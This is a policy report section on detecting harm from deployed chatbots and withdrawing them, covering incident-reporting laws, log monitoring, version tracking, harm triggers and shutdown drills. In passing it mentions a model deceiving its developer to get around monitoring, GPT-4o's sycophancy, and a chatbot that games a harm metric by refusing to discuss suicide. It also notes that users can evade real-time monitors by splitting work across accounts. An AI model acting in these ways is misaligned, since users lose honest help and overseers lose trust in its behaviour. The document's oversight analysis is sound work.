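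How much harm a cap on use prevents depends on how the harm comes to light. If dependence on a chatbot takes 270 days to become visible however many people use it, capping use at a tenth of its normal level during that time prevents 90 per cent of the harm before detection. If investigators instead need a certain number of injured users to recognise the problem, the same cap makes detection take ten times as long, and just as many people suffer before anyone notices.

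## What monitoring and reporting would make withdrawal work

When a hosted model causes harm slowly, most of the delay comes before anyone recognises the problem, so switching the model off faster would prevent little of the harm. For withdrawal to work, someone must learn of the harm early and trace it to a version of the model, and the developer must have decided beforehand how much harm is too much. Few arrangements for doing this existed by late 2026. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents were the furthest along.

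### Who must report an incident, and how fast

The EU and three American states have such laws. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The state laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

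| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 in cases such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | In force |
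| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Signed in July 2026 |

All three states also give a developer 24 hours to alert the police or a public safety agency if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). New York's 72 hours begin once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

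It is unclear when companies must start reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, under which Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system start only on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Digital Policy Alert nevertheless lists the duty as in force since August 2026 for AI in regulated products. The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but announced a draft eight weeks after that deadline in a consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025).

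Most chatbots fall under the general-purpose rules instead, which took effect in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the Code agree to follow their first report of an incident with updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also agree to look for incidents in the press, research papers and databases, and to give users a clear way to report them.

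These deadlines, like OpenAI's own disclosure targets, start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't speed up detection.

### Incidents that fall outside the state laws

The Hugging Face breach was an early test of California's law, and officials decided the law did not cover it. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

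Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, trace the gap to the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is identical in all three states. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. A company may not know whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the law therefore requires a company to have, before it reports, the information that reporting should produce.

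The same definition would probably not cover a suicide like Adam Raine's. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot is not obviously a loss of control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The EU's definition fits such cases better because it includes incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly". Under the Code, a company that learned of a likely link would have to report it within days.

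Reports to California also contain little that would help anyone decide whether to withdraw a model. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four items for the form: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not require the model's version or the number of people who used it. The EU Code requires signatories to report the chain of events, the model's role, a root cause analysis, and any corrective action.

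The public will learn even less. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. CalMatters (2025) points out that readers will not be able to tell which models were involved. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, so none of the three states has published a count yet, and the AI Office does not appear to have published one either. At the August hearing, the chair of the responsible committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. Without a count, a year with no reports could mean either that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them.

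Companies and researchers both want a broader duty to report incidents. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, even if it hurt no one. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem.

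A broader reporting duty could overwhelm the people who read the reports. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody could investigate every conversation, and most would have nothing to do with a fault in the model. It would make more sense to report deaths and severe injuries individually and common harms as quarterly totals for each version. The state laws already require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and developers could include these totals there.

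Regulators in different countries could combine such reports more easily if they asked the same questions. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria that describe an incident, the harm and the system involved. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) aims to align with this framework wherever possible. Shared fields would also help remove duplicates, such as the OECD monitor's three entries for the German wiki. However, the framework is voluntary, and companies can still withhold incidents where national law allows it.

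### Searching usage logs for rising harm

Incident reports work best for rare, striking events. A developer has to search its logs to notice that a common harm has become more frequent.

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system designed to monitor AI conversations while protecting users' privacy. An AI model extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as the topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short summary of each group that leaves out private details. Clio drops any group with too few users, because a small group might identify someone. Analysts see only the summaries and sizes of the remaining groups. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at about $50.

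Clio is good at revealing unexpected uses. It is less suited to finding severe but rare harms, because its privacy rule removes the smallest groups of conversations. Once a developer knows which harm to look for, it can check every conversation with a classifier, but even with a good classifier, small changes in how often the harm occurs are hard to see.

OpenAI put the share of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning at 0.15 per cent. If a classifier caught 80 per cent of these users and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 0.62 per cent of all users, and about four in five of those flags would be wrong. If a new version of the model raised the true rate by a fifth, to 0.18 per cent, the flagged rate would rise only to 0.64 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change, the developer would need about 1.7 million users on each version, six times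 as many as with a perfect classifier. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but most products do not. Trained staff can remove the false flags and reduce the number of users needed, but they have to read private conversations to do it.

The classifier also has to stay the same. If the developer improves it in March, the measured rate will change that month even if users are no worse off. Running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations would show how much of the change came from the classifier.

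### Linking use to what happens afterwards

Logs do not show whether a user ended up in hospital. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial that addressed part of this problem. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT and answered questions about their wellbeing. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to chat more.

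A larger study could ask volunteers to link their accounts to their medical records. Suppose one light user in 1,000 goes into hospital with a mental illness each year, and heavy use doubles that risk. The study would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would have the same problem of telling cause from effect.

Developers could avoid that problem by assigning volunteers to versions of the model at random, as they already do in A/B tests, but the difference between two versions is likely to be smaller. If one version raised hospital admissions by a fifth, the study would need about 430,000 people on each version. Linked records are therefore a realistic way to find large effects, but developers would have to rely on their logs to find smaller ones.

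### Outside queries on data that stay with the developer

A developer that measures its own harms can choose what to count and whether to publish the result. An independent body could ask the questions instead, without taking the conversations away, much as the FDA does with insurers' records through Sentinel. One query might work like this:

1. The body defines a single harm, such as encouraging a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, and writes a program that looks for it.
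2. Each developer runs the program on its own logs, separately for every version and week.
3. The developer sends back the number of users, the number flagged, and the share of a random sample of flags that trained reviewers confirmed.
4. The body compares the rates and publishes them by version.

These rates have a denominator, so they would reveal a fault that every chatbot shares, which the reporting ratios used for medicines would not. The body could also check that a developer had run the program properly by holding some conversations through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer which ones, and seeing whether the program flagged them.

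No such body seems to exist. The AI Office comes closest to having the necessary powers. Since the July 2026 amendments, it can order a company that builds a chatbot on its own model to give access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data, and it can appoint outside experts to help. But it can use these powers only to check compliance with the AI Act, which sets no limit on how often a chatbot may encourage a delusion. A new body would also need money and staff who understand both statistics and mental health, and competitors would have to agree on a common data format.

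People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many would object to any outside body running a program on those conversations. Some might stop asking for help. A government could later demand names as well as totals, and a conversation flagged by mistake could lead to a police visit. The reply is that developers already scan conversations for misuse, and the queries would add only a count. The developer can also add a small random number to each total so that nobody can infer whether a particular person is included. This typically changes the total by 10 or 20, which hardly matters for a count of 1,200 but makes a count of five useless.

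This is a fair answer for totals if the law bars the body from receiving individual records and makes it publish every query. It is much weaker for medical records, where the link itself identifies a person. Studies that use such links should require explicit consent, even though volunteers may differ from other users.

### Knowing which version did it

These rates can guide a withdrawal only if the developer knows which version each user had. Suppose a tenth of users receive a new version that doubles the rate of a harm. Across the whole product, the rate rises by 10 per cent. If the starting rate is 0.15 per cent, analysts would need about 1.1 million users in each comparison group to detect that rise. If they can separate the versions, they need only about 16,000 users per group to detect the doubling.

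Each combination of weights, system prompt, filters and memory settings needs its own version number, because changes outside the weights can also alter a model's behaviour. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025 partly by editing its system prompt, and xAI blamed instructions outside the model for Grok's praise of Hitler. The product could display the number beside each answer and include it in exported chats, so that a doctor, journalist or court could identify the version later. A public log would list the date and purpose of each change.

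Some developers already sell dated versions through their APIs, but consumer apps often change while keeping the same name. The state laws require a report before a developer releases a new frontier model or a modified version of an old one. That requirement would cover a major release but might not cover a changed prompt. Developers may object that a detailed log of changes would help attackers find weak filters. They could instead publish an arbitrary version number and a general description, and give the details to a regulator.

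The developer also needs a list of the products that run each version, including those its customers and resellers have built. Dangerous products can be hard to trace. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts a case from 1937, when an American company sold a poisonous liquid form of an antibacterial drug. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the 633 crates, and over 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last of it. A developer can compile most of its list from billing records. The EU is setting up a public database of high-risk systems that could help with the rest, but it will not include ordinary chatbots.

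Developers also have to preserve evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that signs of an approaching incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before anyone knows they matter. Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule need not delay a rollback if the developer keeps a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

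### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a written rule that commits the developer to act at a stated level of harm, so that it doesn't have to make the decision when acting is hardest. Existing triggers mostly concern what a model can do and apply before release. For example, Fortune reported that a hacking threshold led OpenAI to pause some internal work on Astra. No leading developer appears to have published a rate of harm at which it would withdraw a model already in use.

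Setting such a rate means choosing between false alarms and missed harms. Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 100,000 users every week. Reviewers confirm an average of 150 cases of some harm with a harmless version and 180 with a harmful one, but both counts vary by chance.

| Weekly cases that trigger action | False alarms a year with the harmless version | Chance of catching the harmful version in its first week | Average wait to catch it |
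|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3 | 78% | 1.3 weeks |
| 180 | 0.5 | 51% | 2.0 weeks |
| 190 | 0.05 | 24% | 4.2 weeks |

The best trigger depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose one version in 20 is harmful, a false alarm does one unit of damage, and a harmful version does 20 units of extra damage a week. Over a year, the average damage per version is 4.1 units with the lowest trigger, 2.4 with the middle one and 4.3 with the highest. The lowest trigger would result in the least damage if a harmful version did 100 extra units a week, and the highest would if it did two.

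The developer can avoid much of this trade-off by checking a larger sample after an alarm, before it withdraws anything. Among a million users, the harmless version would produce about 1,500 cases and the harmful one about 1,800. A threshold of 1,650 cases would misclassify either version less than once in 1,000 times. If four in five flags are wrong and each takes ten minutes to read, reviewers would need about 125 hours for the weekly sample and about 1,250 for the larger one. That is a small expense for a company with ChatGPT's revenue, and a false alarm would take up some staff time instead of causing a shutdown.

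Rates of distress also rise and fall with the seasons and the news, so a fixed threshold can mislead. The developer can keep a small group of users on the previous version and compare the two groups in the same week. But that comparison would miss a fault in both versions, such as GPT-4o's long-standing sycophancy, so the developer also needs an absolute limit on the rate. A single death with a plausible link to the model should start an investigation, because waiting for the rate of deaths to rise would be indefensible.

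Any trigger also gives the developer a reason to improve the model's score without necessarily improving the model. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide would score well but might leave desperate users with nobody to talk to. An outside body should therefore choose the measure and change it from time to time.

Someone also has to make the trigger binding. *Certified Safe* proposes a system modeled on US aircraft certification. A regulator would approve each powerful model before release and set the conditions of use and the safety measures required afterwards, which could include triggers. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements and to avoid slowing innovation. California offers a quicker route, because the state could already enforce a numerical trigger if a company wrote one into its published safety framework. But SB 53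 does not require companies to include one, and a company that expects enforcement may prefer vaguer wording, like the ambiguous wording at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Drills and outside checks

Gradual release, like a cap on use, limits how many people a fault can reach before anyone detects it. One per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users is 8 million people, which is more than enough for the tests described above. Gradual release does little against a harm that takes nine months to appear, unless the developer keeps some users on the old version for that long. Doing so means running and maintaining two versions, and leaving some customers without the newer one.

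The developer should choose the fallback at the same time and test it for the fault most likely to prompt a withdrawal. Customers can run their own test by switching to the fallback for an hour and recording what breaks.

In a shutdown drill, the developer would cut off a model version for a small share of traffic, without warning its engineers, and measure how long the version takes to stop responding through each access route. This would help the developer find routes that nobody remembered, such as a cloud partner in another region or an old coding tool. A drill will interrupt some customers' work, so the developer should exclude hospitals and similar users and arrange separate drills with them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means for a shutdown, but no leading developer appears to have published the results of a drill.

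Outsiders can check much of this. In June 2026 one programmer's script recorded when Fable 5 stopped answering on a single route. An independent body could run a similar script on every route, from ordinary paid accounts, and publish when each one closed. It could also send a fixed set of questions before and after the shutdown to check whether the company was still offering the old model under a new name. This would cost very little. Only an inspection could establish whether the developer was still using the model internally.

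Inspections are more useful when the company does not control their scope. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. Dunne (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires this. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so they will examine shutdown drills only if the framework requires them.

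### Harms that monitoring cannot catch in time

Most of these measures don't reach open-weight models. A company that sells access to one can search its logs and report incidents, but people who run the model privately send no logs to anyone and can ignore a withdrawal trigger. Evidence from the hosted services could still help the developer fix the fault in its next model or decide not to publish that model's weights, but the copies already in circulation would keep the fault.

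Some harms also happen too quickly for monitoring to help. Someone who wants a model's help designing a pathogen may need only one successful conversation. A weekly sample of 100,000 people from 800 million has a one in 8,000 chance of including that user, and reviewers would probably read the conversation after the user had saved the answer. A monitor that checks every request as it arrives is more likely to catch the conversation, but it must detect the danger within seconds, and a patient user can spread the work over several accounts or models.
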